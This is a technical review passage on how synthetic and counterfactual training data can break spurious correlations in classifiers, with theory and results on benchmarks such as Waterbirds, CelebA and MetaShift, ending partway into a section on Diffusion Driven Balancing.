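# Synthetic Data Against Spurious Correlations, and How Well the Resulting Models Generalise

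## Spurious correlations and how synthetic data can break them

An image classifier learns to label pictures from a training set, a collection of pictures whose labels are already known. Some features that predict a label in that set have nothing to do with what the label means. For instance, most photographs of cows show pasture, so grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal itself does. Machine-learning researchers call this a spurious correlation, and it causes errors when the classifier meets pictures where it doesn't hold. The recognition systems in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) identified cows on alpine pastures correctly but missed or misclassified cows on beaches. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that associated rulers with cancer because lesions photographed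 with a ruler were more often malignant in its training set.

One remedy is to add pictures of cows on beaches and horses on pasture to the training set, so that grass no longer predicts the label. Real pictures like these are scarce, which is how the correlation arose, so researchers edit existing photographs or generate new images.

A core feature is a property of the input, such as the shape of an animal, whose relation to the label stays the same across the conditions of interest. A spurious attribute is a property, such as the background, the scanner that took an X-ray or the style of a text, that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

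### Why ordinary training learns the background

A simple dataset might contain 2,000 photographs, 1,000 of waterbirds and 1,000 of landbirds. In each class, 950 birds appear on the matching background, water or land, and 50 appear on the other one. This example simplifies Waterbirds, a benchmark introduced by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, 95% of which matched the type of bird. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, only 56 of which show a waterbird on land.

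A rule based only on the background classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs correctly. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average loss over the training examples, where loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. A correct answer lowers that average equally whether the model relied on the bird or the lake, and the 100 exceptions are only 5% of the examples.

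Training can favour the background (water or land) even though a rule based on the bird would label all 2,000 photographs correctly, partly because the background rule is simpler. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best rule takes the fewest bits in total, counting those needed to write it down and those needed to encode the labels with its help. In the bird example, encoding the labels with the background rule takes about 0.29 bits per label, or 573 bits for the whole set. A rule that recognises the bird without error needs no bits for the labels, but its total is smaller only if writing it down takes less than 573 bits more than writing down the background rule. With 20,000 photographs in the same proportions, that limit would be ten times as high. Networks do not literally count bits, but Marty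 and colleagues found that, as the data grew, networks trained on coloured digits switched from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts.

The order in which a network learns features also matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a toy problem in which every input is a string of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, and the third entry agrees with the label in most examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a small network trained in the standard way, by repeated corrections on random batches, learns the third entry first and exponentially fast. Once the network uses that entry to classify the majority of examples with confidence, those examples contribute little to further corrections, and learning of the true rule stalls. As the strings get longer, accuracy approaches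 100% on the majority and zero on the exceptions. The proof applies only if the exceptions become vanishingly rare. For a fixed share, such as the 5% here, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

Average accuracy hides this failure. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so the birds form four groups. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background-only rule scores 95% on average and 0% on its worst group. Real networks do better than this rule, but Sagawa and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds still scored only 60.0% on the worst group, compared with 97.3% on average. Those networks had classified every training photograph correctly, including the exceptions, so they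 had in effect memorised the exceptions without learning to classify similar new birds reliably.

### A changed link and a new background

A distribution shift is any difference in distribution between the training data and the data the model is later used on. A shifted test set is one whose distribution is known or presumed to differ from that of the training data. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift in features that play no causal role in determining the label. In correlation shift, the features occur in both training and test data but are associated with different labels in each, while in diversity shift they occur in only one of the two.

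They also give each shift a size between 0 and 1. For each background that occurs in both sets, they add up the absolute differences in the labels' probabilities given that background, then multiply the sum by the geometric mean of the background's two frequencies. Correlation shift is half the total over these backgrounds. Suppose the test set contains the four groups of birds in equal numbers. Waterbirds then make up 50% of the birds on water instead of 95%, and landbirds make up 50% of those on land instead of 95%, so correlation shift is 0.45 and diversity shift is zero. If every test bird stands in a desert, correlation shift is zero and diversity shift is 1.

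The desert is an unseen condition, meaning a value of some attribute that occurs in neither the real nor the synthetic training data. It would stop being unseen if someone generated training images of birds in deserts. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) shows why a correlation shift and a new background can occur separately. The joint probability of a label and an attribute is the probability of the attribute times the probability of the label given the attribute. A new background changes the first factor, and a correlation shift changes the second.

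### Where the generated images have to go

Group balancing makes the label and the spurious attribute statistically independent by reweighting, resampling or adding examples. Whether added images achieve this depends on which groups they go to. Here are two ways to add 1,800 generated images to the 2,000 birds.

| | Real images only | 900 added to each small group | 450 added to every group |
|---|---|---|---|
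| Waterbirds on water | 950 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 950 | 500 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 950 | 500 |
| Landbirds on land | 950 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Waterbirds as a share of images with water | 95% | 50% | 74% |

Adding 900 synthetic images to each small group makes the background uninformative about the label. If the same total number of images is instead spread evenly across all the groups, 1,400 of the 1,900 pictures with water show waterbirds, and a rule that uses only the background is still right about 74% of the time. Adding more images evenly lowers this accuracy slowly, to 55% after 16,000 images. If a generator reproduces the proportions of its training data, the accuracy stays at 95% however many images it adds.

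Counting images this way assumes that a generated landbird on water is as good as a real one. In the balanced set, 900 of the 950 images in each small group are synthetic, and none in the large groups are. Provenance, meaning whether an example is real or synthetic, has therefore become another attribute of the data. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* that models can learn the artefacts of synthesis as new spurious cues.

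### What each method changes and what it keeps

The most direct method keeps the bird and its label and replaces the background. This produces a counterfactual example, an edited copy of a real example in which only one property should change. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) locate the object with one pretrained model, trace its outline with another, and use a generative model to repaint everything outside the outline from prompts such as "lake", "mountain" or "forest". Editing every bird photograph once onto the opposite background, and keeping the originals, would give each group exactly 1,000 images. Random backgrounds balance the groups less well. With four variants of each photograph, half on water and half on land, waterbirds would still make up 59% of the pictures with water,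 because the originals retain the correlation between bird and background. Yadav and colleagues make four variants per image, and they also sample the groups equally during training.

The reverse edit keeps the background and changes the core feature, which flips the label. A duck on a lake becomes a sparrow on the same lake, and "waterbird" becomes "landbird". Yadav and colleagues describe Diffusion Driven Balancing as editing the object in this way, and criticise it for keeping the original background, which may retain its cues. That worry seems overstated if the original photograph also stays in the training set, since the same lake then appears once with each label. An incomplete edit is a greater danger because it can make the label doubtful, as when the sparrow still has webbed feet. A poor background edit doesn't cause this problem, since a duck in front of a badly painted forest is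 still a waterbird.

A third approach generates entirely new images for each group, for instance from the prompt "a gull in a bamboo forest". Wiles and colleagues formalise this as learning a model that generates images given all their attributes, sampling attribute combinations from the desired distribution, and mixing the results with reweighted real data. This works even for a group with no real examples. But no part of the image comes from a real photograph, so pose, lighting and framing may all differ from those in the real images.

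Another method recombines parts of real images. Waterbirds was made this way, by placing real birds on real scenes. CutMix, which Nagano and colleagues use, fills a region of one picture with pixels from another and mixes the two labels in proportion. The parts are real, but the seams between them may look artificial, and the method cannot produce a desert background if no photograph contains one.

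Simulation builds the scene in software, as researchers have done with street scenes from the video game *GTA V*. The programmer sets every attribute and knows every label exactly. Nagano and colleagues identify two drawbacks, the labour of building the simulator and the visible gap between rendered and natural images.

### How a diffusion model generates and edits

Most current image generators for this purpose are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Training mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε to give x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t falls towards zero as the step number t rises, so late steps are almost pure noise. A network learns to estimate the added noise from the noisy image and the step number. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure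 noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until an image remains. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation by running this process on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. They also added a second network that turns a text prompt into vectors, which attention layers feed into the noise estimate at every part of the picture. The same initial noise can therefore become a gull at sea or a gull in a forest, depending on the prompt.

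Inpainting repaints one region of an existing picture, which the user marks with a mask, and leaves the rest. *FreeInpaint* (2025) describes a version in which the network is trained further with two extra inputs, the mask and the picture with the masked part blanked out, so that it learns to fill the hole to match its surroundings. *DeltaDeno* (2025) describes another common method, in which the program keeps the new content inside the mask after each denoising step and overwrites everything outside it with the original at the same noise level. To change the background in a picture of a bird, the user masks everything except the bird. Both methods work on a compressed version of the image, so the bird in the result is a close reconstruction unless the program pastes the original pixels over it.

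### Methods without synthetic data

The simplest alternative is reweighting. Each of the 50 waterbirds on land counts 19 times in the loss, as does each landbird on water, so the four groups have equal total weight. The arithmetic is the same as in the balanced column of the table, but the training set still has only 50 distinct pictures of waterbirds on land, which a large network can memorise.

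GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), introduced by Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. During training it keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each model update by the weight of the example's group. It requires a group label for every training example. It also requires strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large parameters or early stopping, because a network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss on any group, which leaves the worst-group objective little to correct. With strong regularisation, GroupDRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 88.0% for reweighting.

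Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) instead changes how much weight a network gives to features it has already learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but about 94% when the same birds were shown on plain grey. The networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final decision. DFR therefore trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with one fitted on a small set with equal groups. The bird networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, which may account for some of their bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on simpler images without pretraining,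 except in the hardest case, where a very simple cue predicted the label perfectly and the core feature was complex. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. Their method got better results by using features from all layers.

None of these methods adds new images. When the correlation is perfect, a case that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explicitly includes among spurious correlations, the small groups are empty. Reweighting and GroupDRO then have no examples from those groups to emphasise, and DFR has to get its balanced set from elsewhere. Synthetic data can fill the empty groups and supply that balanced set.

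### Two questions about success

To test whether a model has stopped using the cue, one can measure its worst-group accuracy on birds over water and land, or swap the background of a test picture and check whether the prediction changes. These tests use kinds of background that were in the training data. Testing whether the model works under unseen conditions requires new data, such as pictures taken in deserts or with a different camera, or scans from another hospital.

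A model that no longer relies on a spurious cue may still generalise poorly. A network trained on the balanced bird images may treat lake and forest backgrounds alike and still misclassify a gull against snow. A classifier that still relies on a cue may also do well at a new hospital, because the cue happens to hold there or is missing. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) reports a similar result for skin-cancer images. The models learned robust features but still used spurious ones whenever the test images contained them. Unfamiliar test data could reduce that reliance, so a good score on those images would not have revealed that the models still used the spurious features when they were present.

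## What theory requires for the method to work

Balancing the bird photographs with generated images makes the background useless as a predictor in the training set. Whether the classifier then does well wherever birds and backgrounds are correlated differently depends on how the pictures came about and how faithful the generated ones are. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) proves that it does under stated assumptions. The paper's running example is a classifier that reads a hospital note X and predicts the patient's condition Y. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so the writing style of the caregiver C also predicts the condition. The same argument applies to the birds, with the background as C.

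### What may change and what must stay fixed

The proof concerns a family of distributions, each a product of four factors:

P(X | X*, C) · P(X* | Y) · P(Y) · P̃(C | Y)

X* stands for the core features, such as the bird itself. P(Y) gives the frequency of each label, P(X* | Y) describes what birds with that label look like, and P(X | X*, C) describes how a bird and a background combine into a picture. All three are the same throughout the family. Only P̃(C | Y), the frequency of each background among birds with a given label, varies, and it can take any value. For example, 95% of waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, while another member of the family has only 5% on water.

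One member of the family is the unconfounded distribution P⊥, in which the attribute is independent of the label and takes each of its K values equally often. Feder and colleagues show that the classifier with the lowest error rate on P⊥ is min-max optimal over the family, meaning that no other classifier has a lower worst-case error rate.

The proof has three steps. First, the error rate of any classifier that uses only X* depends only on the joint distribution of X* and Y, which is the same in every member of the family, so its error rate is the same everywhere. Second, under P⊥ the background carries no information about the label, so the rest of the picture doesn't help predict the label once X* is known. The best classifier on P⊥ therefore picks the most likely label given X*. Third, any other classifier has at least as high an error rate on P⊥, and since P⊥ belongs to the family, its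 worst-case error rate is at least as high too.

The second step assumes that X* is recoverable, meaning that some function of the image gives the core features exactly. If birds are harder to recognise against water than against land, even a classifier that ignores the background will make more errors wherever more birds are on water. Where the old correlation between background and label persists, a min-max optimal classifier may also be less accurate than one that uses both the bird and the background, unless the bird alone determines the label.

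### Why exact edits reach the target

The training data do not come from P⊥. Feder and colleagues therefore rewrite each note as each of the K caregivers would have written it, and minimise the average loss over all the versions:

R_aug(h) = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

N is the number of original examples, h is the classifier and ℓ is the loss. xᵢ(c) is the version of example i with attribute value c, and yᵢ is its unchanged label. With 2,000 birds and two backgrounds, the sum runs over 4,000 pictures, half of which are originals.

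If every version is exactly what the other attribute value would have produced, the expected value of this augmented risk equals the risk under P⊥. This holds because the attribute affects neither the label nor the core features, so changing it leaves both unchanged. The pictures with background c then follow the distribution that would result from placing every bird on that background, and averaging over the backgrounds gives P⊥. With enough data, minimising the augmented risk therefore leads to the min-max optimal classifier.

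This equality requires only that the edited pictures for each label have the right distribution. The edited waterbirds as a group must look like waterbirds in forests, but an edited picture of a gull does not have to show how that particular gull would have looked there.

Learning such edits from data requires two more assumptions. The first is strong ignorability, which means that the versions X(c) are independent of the attribute value that actually occurred, given some recorded auxiliary data M. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always writes the reading down. A language model trained to imitate her notes may insert false readings into other patients' notes, because it treats a fact about her patients as part of her style. If M includes vital signs, the model can compare notes about similar patients. Feder and colleagues used medications, laboratory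 results and vital signs in this way, and classifiers trained with the resulting counterfactual notes did better on notes from other hospitals.

The second assumption is positivity, which requires every attribute value to occur at every value of M. Feder and colleagues write it only as P(m) > 0, but their formula averages P(X | C = c, M = m) over m, so every caregiver must have written notes about every kind of patient. For the birds, with the label included in M, positivity requires some real waterbirds on land. If the correlation is perfect, there are none, and learned edits need knowledge from another source.

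### How many examples edits save

Reweighting also finds the min-max optimal classifier given unlimited data, but edits do better when data are limited. Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by P(Y)P(C)/P(Y,C), which is 10 for a waterbird on land and 0.53 for a waterbird on water. As a result, 100 of the 2,000 photographs carry half of the total weight, which makes the weighted average noisy.

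Feder and colleagues compare bounds on how far the true risk can exceed the measured one, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The leading term is √(2d · log(1/δ)/N) for reweighting, where d is the mean squared weight, and √(log(1/δ)/N) for exact edits, which does not depend on d. If two labels are equally common and a share r of each label's photographs show its usual background, d = 1/(4r(1 − r)). For the birds, r is 95% and d is 5.26, so 2,000 reweighted photographs are worth about 380 balanced ones. At r = 99% d reaches 25, and for a perfect correlation it is infinite. Feder and colleagues define d with the two distributions swapped, which would give 1.81 for the birds and never exceed 2, but the noise in the weighted average depends on the mean squared weight.

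N is the number of original photographs, so it is 2,000 even though the edited set contains 4,000 pictures. The edited copies add knowledge of how the attribute affects the input, but Feder and colleagues stress that they are not additional independent examples.

Inexact edits add two terms to the bound. The first is the distance between the edited pictures and the true ones, measured as the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any set of pictures, averaged over the attribute values. The second is the combined error of the best classifier on the edited data and on P⊥. It accounts for edits that make labels wrong. For example, if an editor turned every waterbird into a landbird and every landbird into a waterbird, the collection would look realistic but every label would be wrong. More photographs do not shrink either term, so reweighting can outperform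 bad edits when there is enough data. In Feder and colleagues' simulations, however, reweighting was better only when the edits were very poor.

### Balancing groups and intervening on examples

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, ask when group balancing gives a robust classifier. They define the jointly balanced distribution as

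Q(X,Y,C) = P(X,Y,C) · P(Y)P(C)/P(Y,C)

which equals P(X | Y,C) · P(Y) · P(C). The examples within each group stay as they are, and only the sizes of the groups change. A generator that produces new images for each group imitates Q. Editing the background of single photographs imitates an intervention, which sets C in each example and leaves alone everything that C does not cause. It is easy to confuse these two targets because both make label and attribute independent. Whether they are the same distribution depends on the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

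Schrouff and colleagues tested four graphs, three of them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and the attribute controlled the colour of a strip of noise at the top of the image. They tested the fourth on Amazon reviews. A language model predicted from the text whether readers had found a review helpful, and the attribute was an artificial suffix on common words such as "the". The test data had no link between attribute and label.

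| Task | Training data | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour linked to label | Original | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, colour linked to label | Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, suffix linked to label | Only the labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, suffix linked to label | Label and suffix balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second attribute | Balanced on colour only | 64.7% | 55.5% |
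| Digits, colour depends on label and attribute | Balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |

In the simple digit task, a hidden common cause links the label, which determines the digit's shape, and the attribute, which determines the colour. Red noise appeared on 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy. It also removed the colour from the network's internal representation. The accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted colour from that representation fell from 99.6% to chance.

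Here balancing and intervening give the same distribution, apart from how common each colour is. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing leads to the best invariant classifier if the core feature is independent of the attribute given the label, and the rest of the input is independent of the label and the core feature given the attribute. Pasting birds onto randomly chosen scenes satisfies the first condition, but natural photographs may violate it. For example, if the waterbirds photographed on land were mostly geese, generating more images like them would add geese on land, and ducks would still appear mainly on water. Swapping backgrounds would put ducks on land as well.

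### When the input causes the label

In the review task, the core feature causes the label rather than the reverse, because a review's content affects whether readers find it helpful. A hidden cause also affects the helpfulness votes and is linked to the suffix. With this causal structure, balancing the data creates a new correlation.

For example, suppose half of all reviews have good content and half have generous readers, independently of content. Reviews with both advantages get a helpful vote 90% of the time, those with one 50% and those with neither 10%. Reviews for generous readers are always informal, and the others are always formal. In the original data, content and style are unrelated. But because formal reviews don't have generous readers, the helpful ones are more likely to have good content (83%, against 64% of the helpful informal ones). Balancing enlarges the group of helpful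 formal reviews, after which about 60% of formal reviews have good content and only 40% of informal ones do. Among reviews with good content, 79% of the informal ones are helpful and 70% of the formal ones, so the best estimate of helpfulness still depends on style.

Rewriting every review in the other style, while keeping its content and vote, avoids this. Reviews with good content are then helpful 70% of the time in either style. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) covers a broad class of such graphs, in both causal directions. Feder and colleagues cite its theorem that counterfactual augmentation finds the best invariant predictor whenever the association is purely spurious. An association is purely spurious when the part of the input that the attribute does not affect contains all the input's information about the label. A generator trained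 separately on each combination of vote and style has no such guarantee. It would reproduce the 83% and the 64%, so it would have the same flaw as balancing.

In Schrouff and colleagues' experiment, balancing still helped the worst group of reviews, but the model's accuracy on data like its own training data was only 57.4%, compared with 65.8% for the model trained with only the labels balanced. Balancing also interfered with another remedy, a penalty that pushes the model's output to be independent of the attribute. On the original data, a strong enough penalty made accuracy nearly constant however the suffix was linked to the label. On the balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy vary more, because balancing had linked the suffix to the content and the penalty then suppressed useful information about the content.

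### A second attribute and an entangled one

Synthetic data designed to remove one spurious correlation can leave another in place. In the second-attribute task, every digit also had a green cross at the top left or top right. The cross was on a given side for 20% of the low digits and 90% of the high ones. Schrouff and colleagues balanced the colours but left the crosses alone, and worst-group accuracy was 55.5% on test data in which the cross was no longer linked to the label. Recolouring the noise in each image would also fail, because the cross would stay where it was. A generator trained on each combination of label and colour would fail too, because it would learn to put the cross on the usual side. Edits do have a practical advantage, since repainting everything outside a bird's outline can remove several background cues at once, including some that nobody has listed.

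In the entangled task, the attribute was independent of the label, but the noise was red only when the attribute was set to red and the digit was low. Every training image with red noise therefore showed a low digit. In the test data, the attribute alone determined the colour, and the network misclassified almost every high digit with red noise. Part of this failure is due to the test itself, because changing how the colour was determined took the data outside the family of distributions that balancing is supposed to handle.

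The problem also occurs inside the family, as a smaller example from Schrouff and colleagues shows. Let Y and C be independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let the input be 1 if either of them is 1. When the input is 1, the label Y is 1 with probability 2/3, so the best classifier repeats the input. It errs exactly when Y = 0 and C = 1. This happens in 25% of the balanced data, but the share can range from 0 to 50% when the link between C and Y changes.

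Exact editing of the attribute does not help in the entangled task. A high digit would still have blue noise if its attribute were changed, because the label alone is enough to make the noise blue. The edited data would therefore contain the same misleading rule as the balanced data. Giving every digit noise in both colours would break the rule, so the edit has to act on the visible feature. This is harmless when the feature is coloured noise. In Schrouff and colleagues' example from nature, however, the fur colour of bears depends on both the animal and its surroundings, so the same edit would discard real evidence about the species.

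CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, shows how these cases mix in practice. About half of the women in it have blond hair, but only 7% of the men do. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair and tested them on balanced data. Balancing the training set raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average of 83.9%. Pretraining on a large image collection brought worst-group accuracy to 72.6%, while penalising dependence on gender, using the original data, lowered it to 14.6%. They suspect that another attribute, perhaps unrecorded, is linked to hair colour, because the penalty had the same effect in the digit task with the green cross.

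### What the data can reveal about an edit

A counterfactual describes how an example would have looked under a different attribute value. It is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one answer. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove that image counterfactuals are almost never identifiable from images and labels alone, even if the causal graph of the labelled features is known.

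Their example is a set of portraits in which most of the old people are men and most of the young people are women. An editor that has learned only correlations may turn a young woman into a man when asked to make her older. Knowing that age does not affect gender rules out this error, but does not determine whether her hair should turn grey. Suppose 20% of the young and 60% of the old have grey hair. Everyone who is grey when young might also be grey when old, or a person's hair colour when young might be unrelated to their hair colour when old. Both possibilities fit the figures equally well and produce the same overall collection of old faces, but they imply different edits of a given portrait.

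This matters less than it seems to for training a classifier, because the augmented risk depends only on the collection of edited pictures for each label. It matters more when training forces the model to give the same output for a picture and its edit, because each pair must then be right. To address this, Pan and Bareinboim give up exact counterfactuals and guarantee only that an edit respects the causal relations among features that the user has chosen.

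An editor can also go wrong by relying on a single explanation of a text. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, imagine product reviews of which 10% come from sarcastic writers, who sound positive when they dislike a product and neutral when they like it. An editor that receives a positive review will treat the writer as sincere and produce an edited version that sounds negative. If the writer were sarcastic, the edited version should sound neutral instead. If the training set also contains no neutral reviews, nothing prevents the classifier from treating neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues recommend sampling all the likely explanations.

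Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, sort augmentation methods by what they intervene on. CutMix acts on the finished image, so each patch it copies keeps its usual combination of digit, colour and background. Other methods change the spurious attributes, the core feature or both, and in the paper's causal model any of these changes breaks the link between them. Such edits are identifiable only if a program can recover the underlying factors from the image, up to an invertible transformation, which is hard when the factors almost always vary together.

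Reddy and colleagues therefore trained their generators on the small part of the training set that lacked the correlation. One test used images of digits in which the label, digit colour and background colour appeared in a fixed combination 95% of the time. A model trained the ordinary way reached 50.1% accuracy on test images without the correlation. Generating new digits, an intervention on the core feature, raised this to 73.8% with a diffusion model. The same intervention, though the right choice, lowered accuracy to 41.0% with a poorer generator, a generative adversarial network (an older type).

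### Where missing combinations can come from

If a group is empty, a generator trained on the same data has no examples of it to learn from. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data*, removed all blond women from CelebA and trained a diffusion model on the rest. The generated faces scored 41.3 for how well they matched the requested attributes, compared with 96.6 when the training data included all combinations. When asked for blond women, the model generated some faces with beards.

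The model can make this error even if it fits its training data perfectly. To generate a combination missing from those data, the program adds the denoising direction for "blond" to the one for "woman" and subtracts the direction for no prompt. But all the blond people in the training data were men, so the direction for "blond" also points towards male features. Better training on these data only brings the model closer to the wrong distribution. The problem also affects combinations that do appear in the training data. *CoInD* (2025) reports that diffusion models reproduce the dependencies in their training data, and that the errors grow as the attributes become more strongly linked.

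Gaudi and colleagues then trained classifiers for blond hair on 20,000 generated faces, spread evenly over the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Despite the flaws in the faces, worst-group accuracy was 55.8%. In figures they took from another study, ordinary training on the real photographs reached only 4.0%, and GroupDRO, which uses no synthetic data, reached 71.7%. When they added a penalty that forces hair colour and gender to contribute independently to the image, worst-group accuracy rose to 80.7%, while average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.1%. The improvement came from an assumption about faces that the data could not have supplied, and that assumption would fail for attributes that interact, as in the entangled digits.

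A pretrained generator fills the gap using other data, which probably includes blond women and ducks on grass. *SAGE* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a conditional generator to fill underrepresented groups, and reaches 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without being given the group labels. The theory then requires the generated waterbirds on land to resemble those the classifier will be used on. The generator's training data may have correlations too, for instance if most of its ducks on grass have a pond behind them.

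Feder and colleagues suggest comparing the edited examples with real ones that have the same attribute value and auxiliary data. With 50 real waterbirds on land, a researcher can at least look for obvious differences. For a group with no real examples, this comparison is impossible, and confidence in the generated images depends entirely on trusting the generator.

### Shifts outside the family

The min-max guarantee covers only changes in P(C | Y), but each of the other factors can change too. A new camera changes P(X | X*, C), and a region with different species changes P(X* | Y). A change in P(Y) changes the best decision in doubtful cases. Suppose a waterbird is twice as likely as a landbird to produce a certain blurred silhouette. "Waterbird" is the better guess if the two are equally common, but "landbird" is better if only 10% of birds are waterbirds.

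The guarantee also does not cover unseen conditions such as the desert, because the augmented risk averages only over the K attribute values in the training data.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) has a similar limit. Its guarantee holds only across "causally compatible" domains, which share the assumed causal structure, and it requires knowing in advance whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, identify poor generalisation across environments as a weakness of existing counterfactual generators. They prove error bounds for a new method, but it still relies on causal relations that hold in every environment.

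The theorems also describe the best possible classifier, but a trained network may perform worse, even on the balanced distribution. Moving to another hospital can change all four factors at once, because its scanners, patients, disease rates and referral habits may all differ.

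## Image experiments with a known spurious background or attribute

Only experiments can show how close a trained network comes to the best possible classifier. Many use Waterbirds, CelebA or MetaShift, image datasets whose spurious attributes researchers know in advance.

### What changes between training and test

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Waterbird or landbird | Blond or not blond | Cat or dog |
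| Spurious attribute | Water or land behind the bird | Gender | Object near the animal |
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 | About 1,100 |
| Link in training | 95% of each type on its usual background | 24% of women and 2% of men are blond | Cats only with sofas or beds, dogs only with benches or bikes |
| Link in the test set | None | 20% of women and 2% of men are blond | Every animal is with a shelf |
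| Smallest test group | 642 | 180 | 201 |

The scenes in Waterbirds come from four categories: ocean and lake for water, and bamboo forest and broadleaf forest for land. Sagawa and colleagues gave each type of bird equal numbers of water and land backgrounds in the test set, so the test changes the link between bird and background without adding new kinds of background. They balanced the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the length of training, in the same way. It has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set has. They point out that people with real data would usually split off part of the training set for validation, and that this part would be as skewed as the rest.

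The CelebA test set has nearly the same proportions as the training set, so there is hardly any shift. Only the separate score for each group reveals the errors on blond men. (The share of blond people is lower here than in the data that Schrouff and colleagues used.)

In these experiments, MetaShift is a small selection of cat and dog pictures from a larger collection. The correlation between animal and background is perfect in the training set, where no picture shows a cat outdoors with a bench or a dog on a sofa. All the test animals appear with shelves, which are absent from the training set, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the accuracies on cats and on dogs. The validation set, with 34 cats and 47 dogs, also shows shelves, so researchers who use it to choose settings are choosing them for the new background.

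### Repainting the background

Yadav and colleagues make four variants of each image by keeping the object, such as a bird, and replacing the background. A diffusion model paints the new background, and their program then pastes the original object back on top with softened edges, so the object stays almost unchanged. The program discards any variant in which an object detector no longer finds the object.

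They don't simply add these variants to the training set. They first train the network's encoder, the part that turns a picture into a vector of features, to give similar vectors to two variants of the same object. For each picture the loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(z, z′)/τ) ]

Here z is the picture's vector, z⁺ is its partner's vector, and the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch, including the partner. The function s is the similarity of two vectors, from −1 to 1, and τ is 0.2.

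Suppose a batch contains a gull on a lake, the same gull in a forest, and a sparrow on a lake. If the encoder mainly represents the bird, the two gull pictures might have a similarity of 0.9 and the two lake pictures 0.5. The loss for the first picture is then 0.13. If the encoder mainly represents the background, the similarities are swapped and the loss is 2.13. Training to reduce the loss therefore makes the encoder rely less on the background.

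This step uses no class labels, so it treats every other bird in the batch as different, even one of the same species. It therefore favours features that identify the individual bird. Anything else the two variants share, such as a rim of the old lake left inside the gull's outline, also helps to match them.

Yadav and colleagues then add a classification layer and train the network for six more passes through the data. They give all groups equal weight in the first two passes and use GroupDRO in the other four. They set the learning rate of the early layers to a tenth of the last layer's to preserve what the encoder has learned.

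### Repainting the animal

Diffusion Driven Balancing (*DDB*; Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) changes the animal in the picture and its label but keeps the background.

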